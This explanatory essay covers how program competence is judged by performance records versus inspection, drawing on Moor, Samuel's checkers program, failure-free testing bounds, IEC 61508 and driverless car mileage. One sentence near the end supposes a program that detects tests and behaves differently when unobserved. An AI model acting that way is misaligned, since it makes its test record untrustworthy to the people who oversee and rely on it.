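# Judging a program's competence by its performance or by inspecting how it works, and the problem of hidden bugs

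## What does it mean to judge a program competent?

We can judge whether a computer program is good at its job by its performance or by inspecting how it works. To judge performance, we run the program, or watch it in use, and count what it gets right and wrong. This count is its performance record. Building the record by feeding in inputs and checking the outputs, without looking inside the program, is called black-box testing. Inspection means reading the code, checking the design, or proving that the program does what it should. For a neural network that acquired its behaviour from data, it means studying the network's internal activity. The two methods can lead to different conclusions, because a program with an excellent record can have a defect in its code, and a carefully designed one can perform badly.

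James Moor's *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) gives an early account of how the two kinds of evidence relate. Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, asked which decisions people ought not to leave to computers. He thought nobody could answer this ethical question sensibly without knowing which decisions computers make well, and much of the paper is about how to find that out.

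### Ability as an empirical matter

Moor described himself as an empiricist on the subject and made three claims. The first was that a computer's level of ability at a given intellectual activity is essentially an empirical matter, and the second was that people can gather evidence that determines that level. The third was that, for most intellectual activities, it was still unknown whether computers would one day match or exceed people. The first two claims do not depend on the date, but the third described the state of knowledge in 1979, and much of it is now out of date.

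Moor disagreed with both enthusiasts and sceptics about artificial intelligence. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, announced in 1958 that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in the visible future". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus concluded in 1972 that further significant progress was extremely unlikely. Moor thought both claims went beyond the evidence, and one of his examples was DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer data. It was an expert on certain families of molecules, even compared with the best human chemists, but a novice or worse in most of the rest of chemistry. It is hard to see how anyone could have used a general theory of machines to predict where its expertise would end.

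Moor defines competence as the ability to perform at a given level of accomplishment. The definition leaves the level to be specified, and the example of DENDRAL suggests that the range of tasks must be specified too. DENDRAL was competent at identifying certain families of molecules, but not at chemistry as a whole. An ability also extends to tasks that nobody has tried yet, so judging a program competent means inferring something beyond its record.

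### Records, justifications and standards

According to Moor, a computer's performance provides two kinds of evidence about its decisions: the record of those decisions and the justifications the computer produces for them. How useful each is depends on the kind of decision.

Moor calls standards clear when an observer can mark every decision, or every series of decisions, as correct or incorrect. His example is betting on horses, where each pick either wins or loses. After enough races, preferably in varied circumstances, the bettor has a clear record. We can judge his competence mainly by that record, even if he can't explain his winning picks or has excellent reasons for his losing ones.

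When standards are fuzzy, at least some decisions are hard to mark as correct or incorrect. In Moor's example of a professor grading students, there may be no way to count how many grades were "correct", but a colleague can judge whether the professor's reasons for individual grades hold up. The fuzzier the standards, the more an assessment depends on such justifications. They can also matter under clear standards, when the record of performance is missing or people have reason to distrust it. Moor regarded the bettor and the professor as two extremes, with many real decisions between them. He thought decisions under fuzzy standards could still be assessed, since MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, could already explain its advice to doctors.

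Justifications count as performance in this scheme because they are part of the program's output. A doctor who reads a program's explanation still sees only output, and has no other evidence of how the program reached its advice.

### The case for looking inside, and its limits

Analysis of the computer's internal operation is Moor's third kind of evidence, and he takes a position on it in three steps.

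Internal evidence is not essential, at least in principle, because good enough performance gives "a sufficient basis for a justified inductive inference" to competence. Moor supports this by pointing out that we often judge people to be competent decision makers with no information about their internal operation except what we can infer from their performance.

In practice, however, internal evidence can be very useful. Moor mentions the case where a justification would be important but the computer cannot give one. Someone who examines the program may then be able to supply it.

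The last step concerns programs under development. Programmers have to pay close attention to the program itself at that stage, because a well-thought-out program may not perform as expected, and one that generally performs well may have hidden "bugs". So both inspecting a program and observing its performance can mislead.

Good performance can be sufficient for judging a program competent, even though it can conceal bugs, because the inference is inductive. An inductive inference can be justified and still turn out false, as when someone has every reason to trust a bridge but it collapses under them. Moor does not specify how many trials or what rate of success would be "good enough", though a great deal depends on where that threshold is set.

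Moor is more definite that inspectors will usually find it unhelpful to ask whether a computer decides on the same basis as a human being, because the answer depends on how the basis is described. A checkers program looks a few moves ahead, as a human player does, but it scores positions with a polynomial, which a human player does not. Moor cares whether the basis, whatever it is, can reliably produce a reasonable level of performance. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had objected that even when computers judge human affairs correctly, they do so on bases that no human being should accept. Moor replied that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence, since a computer never catches a bacterial infection but may still be very good at making decisions about them.

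### Faults and failures

People tend to use "bug" for both a defect in a program and the trouble the defect causes, but it helps to distinguish the two. For example, a small program that counts the days between two dates might treat every fourth year as a leap year. That is nearly right, but most century years, including 2100, have no leap day.

The line of code that makes 2100 a leap year is a fault, a defect that has been in the program since the author typed it. A failure is an occasion when the program does the wrong thing, here by giving a count that is one day too high. Each request for a count is a demand. The program's conditions of use are the kinds of demands it receives in real operation and how often each kind comes up.

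Suppose a public library uses the program today to work out overdue fines. No loan runs near February 2100, so the program calculates every fine correctly. A property company uses the same program to count the days in 99-year leases. Every lease it signs this year runs past February 2100, so every count is wrong. Both offices run the same code with the same fault, so the difference in performance comes entirely from the conditions of use.

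The program is competent to handle the library's loans, despite its fault, but not the leases. Moor's first and last steps both hold in this example, because the library's record supports the inference that the program will go on handling three-week loans, but does not reveal the defect. The problem arises when someone extends the inference beyond the conditions that produced the record, which is easy to do without noticing if one has seen only a long column of correct answers.

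### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that knowledge on actual occasions. A tired speaker can garble a sentence without having forgotten any grammar. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines, where a failure may likewise come from the circumstances of the test rather than from a lack of ability. Moor's "competence" is closer to being able to do a job than to Chomsky's knowledge of a language. But in both senses, an observer has to infer competence from what happens on particular occasions.

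One success does not prove an ability, since a bettor who picks horses at random will sometimes pick a winner. One failure does not disprove it either, since a bettor who is right four times in five is still remarkably good. How much a single failure counts depends on how reliable the program is claimed to be. It refutes the claim that the program never errs, but barely affects the claim that it is usually right.

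Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, chose the demanding end of that scale. They tested language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce answers in words, on a simple task. The model reads a shuffled list of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and has to say whether the person at one end of the line is in front of the person at the other. The rule is the same for four people and for a thousand. Jiang and Zhai also reworded each problem without changing the answer, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" might become "Bob is behind Amy". They counted a model as meeting their condition for competence only if it got both versions right across the whole family of problems.

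The paired questions revealed inconsistencies that an average score would have hidden. With 1,024 people in the line, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly but got both forms right in only 56.8% of the pairs that it answered in a usable format. Over all lengths, GPT-5-mini got one form right and the other wrong in about a third of the pairs, but the errors in each direction roughly cancelled out, so it scored 70.0% on one form and 72.0% on the other. Changing "in front of" and "behind" to "left" and "right" lowered GPT-4.1's score on the original questions from 93.1% to 70.9%.

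Those models answered with little or no step-by-step reasoning. When Jiang and Zhai set a newer model, GPT-5.4, to high reasoning effort, it scored above 99% on both forms for lines of up to 1,024 people. At 2,048 people, it scored 94.0% on the original form and 65.0% on the reworded one. The longer questions also differed somewhat in presentation, so length may not fully explain the drop. Still, the result fits Jiang and Zhai's general position that a finite test can expose a failure of competence, but success on it is evidence of competence only within the range it covered.

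By Moor's definition, a model that is right 99% of the time is competent at the 99% level, which is enough for many purposes. Their strict condition suits a case like this one, where the rule is so simple that anyone who had grasped it should be able to apply it to any list, given enough patience.

### Samuel's checkers program

Moor's main example of a computer making decisions was the checkers (draughts) program that Arthur Samuel developed at IBM from the 1950s. It looked ahead a few moves, scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of board features, and adjusted the weights as it played, sometimes against itself. Moor wrote that the program had beaten a champion and called this impressive, but he added that the computer would need a substantial record of play against a variety of opponents to really establish its competence.

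He was right to ask, and the evidence is weaker than he seems to have known. The win was a single game in 1962 against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut. IBM's research newsletter presented Nealey as a former state champion and one of the nation's foremost players. Jonathan Schaeffer, who later led the team behind a far stronger checkers program called Chinook, reviewed the evidence in a book chapter reproduced in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. Nealey had not yet been state champion when he played the game. He won the title four years later, in a championship that no recognised master had ever won, and he seems to have made his name by beating local players. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now calls him a "self-described" master.

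According to Chinook's analysis, the game was a draw until Nealey moved his last man off his back row, which let the program get a king without giving anything up in return. The program then made a serious mistake by weakening its own back row. Nealey could have forced a draw but missed the chance. In his notes to the published game, Samuel called the program's mistaken move "le coup de maître", the master stroke, and Nealey wrote afterwards that the machine had played the ending without a misstep.

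This slightly complicates the idea of clear standards. Moor says checkers has clear standards because a series of moves either leads to a win or does not. But by that standard, a win makes the whole series correct, including any bad moves. The program failed on that move, in the sense of doing the wrong thing, and the score could not show it. Neither the program's author nor his opponent caught the mistake by studying the moves, and apparently no one mentioned it in print until Schaeffer did.

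Nealey and the program played a six-game rematch by post the following year, and Nealey won one game and drew five. In 1966 Samuel took the program to the world championship match between Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, where it played four games against each of them and lost all eight, in Schaeffer's words "rather easily". Including its earlier win, the program had one win, five draws and nine losses in fifteen games. It changed throughout those years, so this is not strictly the record of one program, but the changes were meant to make it stronger. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel reported that its play had improved greatly but that it still could not outplay masters.

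The first result became much better known than the later ones. In 1979, the year of Moor's paper, a writer in *Omni* magazine stated that computers had become unbeatable at checkers several years earlier. McCarthy and Feigenbaum (1990), two leading figures in artificial intelligence, still wrote in their obituary *Arthur Samuel* that the program had beaten a state champion who ranked fourth in the nation. In 1992, Schaeffer asked a Canadian funding official why his agency had turned down a proposal for research on checkers. The official began by asking whether Samuel had not solved the game thirty years earlier.

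Samuel's program also contained a long-lived fault. In May 1977 it played a program from Duke University and got into trouble while following what it reported as "book" moves, that is, stored moves from published checkers guides. A few days later Samuel wrote to Eric Jensen of Duke from the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and explained what had probably happened. In about 1954 operators at IBM had punched the guides' moves onto cards for him. The guides also printed losing moves, labelled as such, and Samuel had not thought to tell the operators to leave them out, so they were stored along with the good ones.

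Many, but not all, of these errors came to light during play over the years. Where the guides gave several moves for a position, the program stored up to four and chose among them at random. A losing move could therefore be stored with three sound ones and do no harm until a game reached that position and the program happened to choose it. Late in the project a checkers expert went through the book games and found all sorts of errors, though Samuel thought that even the expert might have missed some. For the Duke match Samuel had gone back to an earlier version of the program, which still contained the uncorrected moves. He suspected that he had lost the game because of them but would not yet offer this as an excuse, since he had given his checkers books away and could not check.

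### Competent by whose standard?

Checkers players agree on what counts as winning, but for most of the decisions that concerned Moor, someone has to choose the standard first. He imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only picked out the fifth of the staff with the least seniority. Even if the program sorts employees by length of service flawlessly, that doesn't establish whether there should be a layoff. So Moor wanted people to ask what exactly a computer is supposed to be competent at, as well as how anyone has demonstrated it.

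Moor then treated values as a further matter, to take up once the facts about competence are in, and concluded that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values ought to be. The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that no one could follow this rule. She argues that, given what values are and how closely they are intertwined with computer decision making, we cannot hand decisions to computers without handing over values too.

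An earlier paper, *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2024), discusses a program that decides which advertisements a social network's users see. For each viewing, the program runs an auction whose result depends on advertisers' bids and how likely the user is to click. The researchers Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker used it to place an advertisement for science and engineering jobs, worded to be gender-neutral, and fewer women than men saw it. Young women are more expensive to reach because companies selling products especially want their attention, so a program that takes cost into account will tend to show a job advertisement to other people.

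According to Johnson and Verdicchio, the bias against women arose from the code together with the auction, the other advertisers' preferences and the meaning that people attach to the outcome, and was not in the code itself. If they are right, an inspector could read every line of the program, find that it meets its specification, and not notice any problem. The performance record would not settle whether the program is competent either. Using the same data, someone who judges it by the price of each click can call it highly competent, while someone who judges it by whether women and men have the same chance of hearing about the job can call it incompetent.

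Moor's view that competence is an empirical matter still holds, because once people have fixed a standard, how well the program meets it is a question of fact. His plan to establish competence first and consider values afterwards is harder to defend, because a tester must choose between cheap clicks and equal reach before marking even the advertising program's first decision right or wrong.

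## How much does a run without failures show?

Moor left open how much good performance justifies an inference to competence. The easiest record to analyse is a perfect one, in which a program has handled many demands without failing. This is the best result a black-box test can give, but a program with a small chance of failing on each demand can still get through a long run by luck. Working out when luck stops being a plausible explanation takes some arithmetic.

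### The 3/n bound

Suppose that a program fails on each demand with probability p, independently of the others. It gets one demand right with probability 1 − p, and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A program that fails once in a hundred demands on average will get through 100 demands without a failure about 37% of the time, and through 1,000 about four times in 100,000.

Statisticians usually rule out a failure probability p if it would produce n trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out, called the 95% upper bound, solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 5% becomes 1% and the bound rises to about 4.6/n.

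After 1,000 demands without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.003, or three failures per thousand demands. The program may be far better than that, or even perfect, but the record doesn't show which. Lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many demands without a failure.

For a program that runs continuously, such as one that controls an aircraft, engineers count hours instead of demands, and the bound is 3 divided by the number of failure-free hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discussed the best-known target of this kind, which allows a civil airliner fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per 10⁹ hours of operation. They pointed out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft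 has many critical systems. Supporting the target at 95% confidence would require 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the program.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

The bound limits how bad a program could be, but people about to rely on one often want to know how likely it is to run for the next month or year without failing. To calculate that, they need a prior, meaning how strongly they believed in each possible failure rate before seeing the test results. They then use Bayesian statistics to update the prior with those results.

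Littlewood and Strigini began with an observer who has no idea what the failure rate is, and who treats every rate as equally likely beforehand. A program that fails at a rate of r per hour survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−r·t₀), where e is about 2.718. After watching t₀ hours without a failure, the observer gives each rate a weight in proportion to that probability, so high rates lose nearly all their weight. At any given rate, the program survives a further t hours with probability e^(−r·t). Averaging this over all the rates, with their new weights, gives the chance of surviving a further t hours:

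t₀ / (t + t₀)

A program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a one in ten chance of another 9,000 and about a one in a thousand chance of another million. An observer who wants an even chance of 10⁹ more hours has to watch it run without failing for 10⁹ hours first.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that this prior is rather unrealistic. They chose it because a more common way of representing ignorance gives no usable prediction when there have been no failures. The prior does match the 3/n bound, since an observer who starts with it ends up 95% sure that the failure rate is below 3/t₀. Someone with a different prior may be more or less sure after the same test.

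A similar rule, usually credited to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, applies to separate demands. If every probability of success from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, then after n successes in n demands, the chance that the next demand succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 1,000 successes, that chance is 1,001/1,002, but the chance that the next 1,001 demands all succeed is again one half.

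Littlewood and Strigini applied Laplace's rule to methods of developing software. A company may argue that its new product must be extremely reliable because its method has always produced reliable products. If the method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the rule gives the eleventh product a one in twelve chance of falling short. They thought even this was probably optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in ways that nobody knows how to measure, and because few methods had much of a documented record of success.

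### What the observer believed beforehand

Most observers know something about a program before they test it, and a favourable prior can make a short test look impressive. Littlewood and Strigini worked through a case where a program must have a median time to failure of 10⁶ hours, meaning an even chance of running that long without failing, but is tested for only 10³ hours. They looked for priors that would let an observer conclude, after a test without failures, that the program met the requirement.

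One observer who reaches that conclusion initially believed the program had a 45.8% chance of running for a million hours, and the test raised this to 50%. Another started at 49.9% and also ended at 50%. In both cases, a thousand hours of running added very little to the observer's confidence.

Their formula allows bigger shifts. An observer can start by giving the program a 25% chance of running for a million hours without failure and finish at 50%, if he also gives it a 50% chance of failing within the first thousand. He believes, roughly, that programs either break early or last a very long time, so surviving the first thousand hours doubles his confidence. But the test doesn't check his belief that programs that survive this period will last. He needs some other basis for it, such as long experience with similar programs or knowledge of how this one works. Littlewood and Strigini accepted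 that strong priors can be legitimate, but insisted that they must have a scientific foundation.

### Waiting for a rare failure

In the same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA's Langley Research Center reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in 10⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. If engineers run several copies side by side, they can expect the first failure after that time divided by the number of copies.

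| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ hours, or 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 10⁹ hours, or 114,155 years |
| 100 | 10⁸ hours, or 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 10⁶ hours, or 114 years |

Butler and Finelli thought that the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies to be tested, and with ten copies the test would take about 114,000 years. That is a minimum, because an estimate based on a single failure has a very wide margin of error. By the 3/n rule, a failure-free run would have to last three times as long to support the same target.

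### Why debugging does not shorten the wait

In practice, programmers fix the fault behind a failure and run the program again, so the gaps between failures tend to grow. A reliability growth model fits a curve to those gaps to estimate how reliable the latest version is. Littlewood and Strigini considered these models accurate in many cases, and useful for modest reliability targets.

Butler and Finelli checked this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 at the first recorded stage of debugging to about 0.0008 at the sixth. For a program that handles ten inputs a second, the target of one failure in 10⁹ ten-hour flights is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that target. But the last of those bugs would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴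 inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures assume that the trend holds far beyond the data, which nobody could check without doing the testing.

Testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures. A fault that causes a failure every hour will probably be found on the first day, while one that causes a failure every century will probably remain. Each successive fix therefore takes longer to reach and improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini showed this effect in test data from a command and control system. Part of their table appears below, with times in the testers' units of execution time.

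| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time divided by mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37.0 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.1 |

Between the first row and the last, the total test time rose almost twelvefold, while the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. These figures come from one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini reported the same pattern consistently in their work. The pattern can become extreme, since about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused trouble only about once in 5,000 years of running.

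A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the new one might be. Most growth models don't account for this. When lives depend on a program, the cautious course is to treat the repaired version as a new program and restart the count of failure-free hours.

### What the bound takes for granted

The 3/n bound follows from the mathematics only under certain conditions:

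- The tester draws demands from the same mix that the program will meet in use.
- The demands are independent of one another, and nothing left over from earlier demands affects how the program handles the next one.
- Nobody changes the program, or the machine it runs on, during the test or afterwards.
- Whoever keeps the record notices every failure.

The date-counting program with the faulty leap year in 2100 shows what happens when the first condition is false. Suppose an office uses it mostly for short loans, but one request in twenty concerns a 99-year lease, and the program gets all of those wrong. A tester who tries 3,000 short loans will see no failures and calculate an upper bound of 0.001 on the probability of failure. The true probability in that office is 0.05, fifty times as high. If the tester had drawn the 3,000 requests from the office's own files, the program would have failed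 on about 150 of them.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the mix of inputs in the test must be identical to the mix in use, not just similar. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode, which stops it from doing its normal job. The supplier's records contain no such episodes. If the combination occasionally occurs in a customer's plant, the software will occasionally fail there, even though the inputs otherwise match the old records.

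Tests don't have to cover every kind of real demand if the reliability target is modest. If the tests left out a kind that makes up one real demand in a thousand, the omission can add at most one in a thousand to the probability of failure. That hardly matters to someone who needs the program to be right 99% of the time, but it is far too much for a claim of one failure in ten million.

Violating the other conditions can be just as serious. If a tester's 1,000 demands consist of the same ten repeated a hundred times, a program that always treats the same input the same way has passed only ten tests, and the upper bound is about 26% instead of 0.3%. If the person checking the outputs notices only one failure in ten, the bound after 1,000 apparently clean demands is 3% instead of 0.3%.

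Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, use examples like these to argue that the whole approach is usually mistaken. They imagine a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. The counter goes back to zero after 65,535, which makes the program produce a wrong answer. After 65,535 correct runs, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about one failure in 22,000 runs, but the next run is certain to fail. In another example, a program that cannot handle 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016. It works for 35,040 hours, until the end of 28 February 2020, and fails the next day.

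Ladkin (2022) replies in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that these cases show only that people must respect the conditions. The counter carries information from one run to the next, so the runs are not independent. Safety engineers avoid this by resetting the memory each time. The second program takes the date as an input, and runs on past dates cannot sample future ones. Ladkin's example of a suitable program runs in a device that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. It responds to a single signal, returns to the same starting state after every use, and works in surroundings that the industry has studied for decades.

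Ladkin is right about the mathematics, and Daniels and Tudor concede that the method may suit a simple interlock that stores nothing between uses. The harder problem is that no one can tell from a clean record whether the conditions hold. For its first 65,535 runs, the counter program produces the same outputs as a program with no counter. Usually someone has to look at the code or the design to learn that memory carries over or that the date matters, though occasionally a well-chosen experiment is enough. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a case where developers assured the assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals in any way. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

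This qualifies Moor's view that evidence about a program's internal operation is not essential in principle. An inference from a clean record relies on assumptions about how the program works, even if they are unstated, and in practice inspecting the program is often the most direct way to check them.

### "Proven in use"

These conditions matter commercially because companies would like to reuse software that has worked well for years instead of writing it again. In industrial safety, they often do so under IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions. It defines four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and the higher the level, the lower the permitted rate of dangerous failures. A "proven in use" claim is an argument that existing software is good enough for a safety function because of its operating history.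 Annex D of Part 7 (2010 edition) tabulates how much failure-free history each level requires, using the same constants, 3 and 4.6, as the bounds above.

Ladkin and Littlewood object to what they call plugging in the numbers. They describe a typical client who wants to run a SIL 3 function on an existing operating system. SIL 3 requires fewer than one failure in 10⁷ hours, which by their calculation takes 3 × 10⁷ failure-free hours at 95% confidence. The client has logs of about 10⁸ hours and considers the matter settled. (Annex D's own table, as Daniels and Tudor reproduce it, aims at the stricter end of the band and asks for 3 × 10⁸, so even the arithmetic depends on which figure one picks.)

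The problem is what counts as one trial. An operating system keeps information in memory until it shuts down, so anything that happens after start-up can affect what it does later. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore treat everything it receives from start-up to shutdown, including the order and timing, as a single input. A sequence that long will almost never occur twice. They conclude that the numbers hold only if exactly the recorded sequences occur again in the new application, and they cannot see how anyone could demonstrate that.

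This is stricter than the mathematics requires, because past input sequences can be informative even if they never recur. The client still has to show that the new plant will produce the same mix of sequences as the old installations did, and nobody can describe that mix for inputs so long and varied. Yet Annex D recommends the approach as particularly appropriate for operating systems, as Ladkin (2015) points out in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*.

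Refusing all such claims can mean replacing software that has a long record of good service with software that has almost none. Ladkin tells of a colleague whose company makes sensors for chemical plants and other industrial processes. Its software has not caused a failure in decades, but the company wrote it before IEC 61508 existed, and the standard nominally requires a rewrite before the software can be used in a new safety application.

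The IEC has moved towards a compromise. Its 2016 supplement on reusing software, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, allows proven-in-use claims only for SIL 1 and SIL 2. A third edition of the standard's seventh part will revise Annex D, with new wording, explanations and examples. The IEC closed voting on that part on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association expects the new edition of the standard in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page.

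### What faster computers changed

Butler and Finelli's 1993 calculations assumed that testing a program takes about as long as using it, but they knew that testing can be much faster if the system rarely receives inputs in use. If a system receives one input a day, but a tester can try one every tenth of a second, a test for their extreme target would take about 16 months instead of a million years. They did not expect this to help with flight control, where inputs arrive at least ten times a second.

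Computers have since made fast testing practical for many small programs. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) reported on an automated test of a control algorithm already in service. Ordinary hardware ran and checked 320 test cases per second on each processor core. Supporting a failure probability of one in a million at 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million tests, which a single core could finish in four hours. Ashmore also noted that 32 cores could try every possible input to some small programs within a day, making a statistical bound unnecessary. When reliability is measured per hour of running, the requirement becomes 4.6 million hours, which he thought stretched plausibility.

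In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument after twenty years and agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought that other doubts then became more important, including doubts about the test harness, which feeds inputs to the program and imitates its surroundings, and the oracle, which is whatever decides if each output is correct. In Ashmore's set-up, the oracle took up most of the running time, since the program alone could get through about a million cases a second. If the oracle contains the same mistake as the program, it will mark the wrong answers as right, however many tests are run.

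Meanwhile, some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, needed a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁷ per demand, but the system proposed for a newer reactor design needed no more than 10⁻⁹. Showing that with 95% confidence would take 3 billion simulated demands without a failure. If each test were as quick as Ashmore's, which is optimistic for a reactor, 32 cores would need less than four days. The engineers would then have to persuade a regulator that the simulation, the mix of demands and the oracle were all trustworthy to about one part in a billion.

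How low a failure rate people can demonstrate depends on how much testing they can do, how confident they need to be, and the system itself, which may be a few lines of code without an operating system or a vast network for controlling air traffic. Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though other writers had often credited them with one.

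DO-178B, the aviation industry's guidance on software, set no numerical target for software errors, on the ground that the available methods could not produce trustworthy figures. Its defenders cited Littlewood and Strigini's argument that 10⁻⁹ could not be demonstrated as proof that this policy was right. Littlewood and Strigini rejected this use of their work, replying that the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone puts a number on it. They thought it useful for engineers and the public to know if a calculation showed only limited grounds for confidence in a flight control system before it entered service.

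## When is a good record enough on its own?

Moor's claim that good performance can be sufficient evidence of competence is convincing for a program that sorts letters. The program reads the postcodes on thousands of envelopes an hour, and when it misreads one, the letter goes to the wrong office and arrives a day late. After a few weeks the postal service knows the error rate very precisely, and an engineer's account of how the program works would add little to the service's confidence. The claim is less obvious for programs that drive cars or choose drugs.

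### The analogy with judging people

Moor's main support for the claim is that we already judge people this way. A patient choosing a surgeon may ask how many of these operations she has done and how her patients fared, but he doesn't ask for a brain scan, and nobody could judge her surgical skill from one. For Moor, what matters about the basis of a computer's decisions is that it be "capable of reliably generating a reasonable level of performance". A record is the most direct evidence of that, because someone who studies the mechanism instead still has to work out how well it will perform.

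The analogy is weak because a person's own record is only a small part of what we go on. A driving test usually takes less than an hour, and an hour without a crash is almost no statistical evidence about whether the candidate will kill someone in the next fifty years. Examiners can accept such a short test because millions of people have passed similar ones, and insurers know how often those people crash. The candidate sees the road much as those drivers do and is about as afraid of getting hurt. Examiners also don't test whether she knows that a child may run after a ball that rolls into the street, because practically everyone has known that since childhood.

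A driving test checks only a few skills, but people who have those skills usually have many others that nobody checks. A new program could have the tested skills and none of the others. An examiner therefore starts with good reason to expect the untested skills in a person, but little reason to expect them in a program.

Moor could answer that this background knowledge is itself evidence of performance, since it comes from watching other people drive. That is true, but applying it to a new driver requires assuming that she resembles them in the ways that matter. We assume this because people share a biology and much of their upbringing, so we are relying on a belief about how she works inside, even though nobody has examined her.

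A long enough record can make up for the missing background knowledge about a program. Two observers may start with very different opinions of the program, but if they both watch it handle enough demands, their estimates of its failure rate will converge, provided that neither ruled out the true rate at the start. Programs have an advantage here because thousands of copies can run at once, and the copies are far more alike than any two people are, so their results can all count toward one record. But we need that whole record to judge a program, whereas an hour is enough to judge a human candidate.

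### What kind of record is enough

The letter-sorting machine is an easy case partly because its standards are clear in Moor's sense. Each letter either goes to the right office or doesn't. Without an agreed way to mark decisions, we couldn't count how many were correct.

Another condition is that the machine makes enough decisions to test it as thoroughly as the possible harm requires. If the postal service can tolerate one error in a thousand letters, the 3/n bound requires about 3,000 letters without a mistake, which takes less than an hour. A program whose errors kill people needs a far longer record.

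The postal service also finds out about failures, because misdirected letters come back. An employer that uses a program to screen job applicants soon notices if the program recommends someone hopeless, but never learns how the people it rejected would have done. The program's record can therefore look excellent even if it rejects many good applicants.

The failures must also be tolerable. People can only build up a record by running the program, so somebody suffers the consequences of every failure in it. A late letter is tolerable, but a reactor that fails to shut down is not, which is why engineers test reactor protection software on simulated demands.

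Finally, the program has to stay the same, because its record starts again after an update. A program that can detect tests may break this condition even without an update, by behaving differently when it isn't being tested.

If these conditions hold and the program keeps doing the same kind of work, inspecting it may save time but isn't necessary. Driverless cars meet some of these conditions much better than others.

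### Driverless cars

In 1979, Moor imagined a case in which computers drove cars with far fewer deaths and injuries than people did, and accidents rose sharply whenever people overrode the computers. He thought this would be a persuasive argument for not letting people override them. He did not discuss how anyone would establish that the computers were safer.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their fatality rate is no higher than the existing rate on American roads, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the same reasoning as the 3/n bound, they would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about twelve and a half years.

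That is the best case, in which there are no deaths. If the cars' true fatality rate were 20% below the human rate, testers would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference, which would take the same fleet 500 years. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so demonstrating the same improvement in the injury rate would take 161 million miles. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

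Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, estimates that an average person drives 850,000 miles in a lifetime, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). At that rate, 275 million miles is more than 320 lifetimes of driving. No individual has ever shown by her own record that she is as unlikely to kill someone as the average driver, so we license people almost entirely on what we know about other people.

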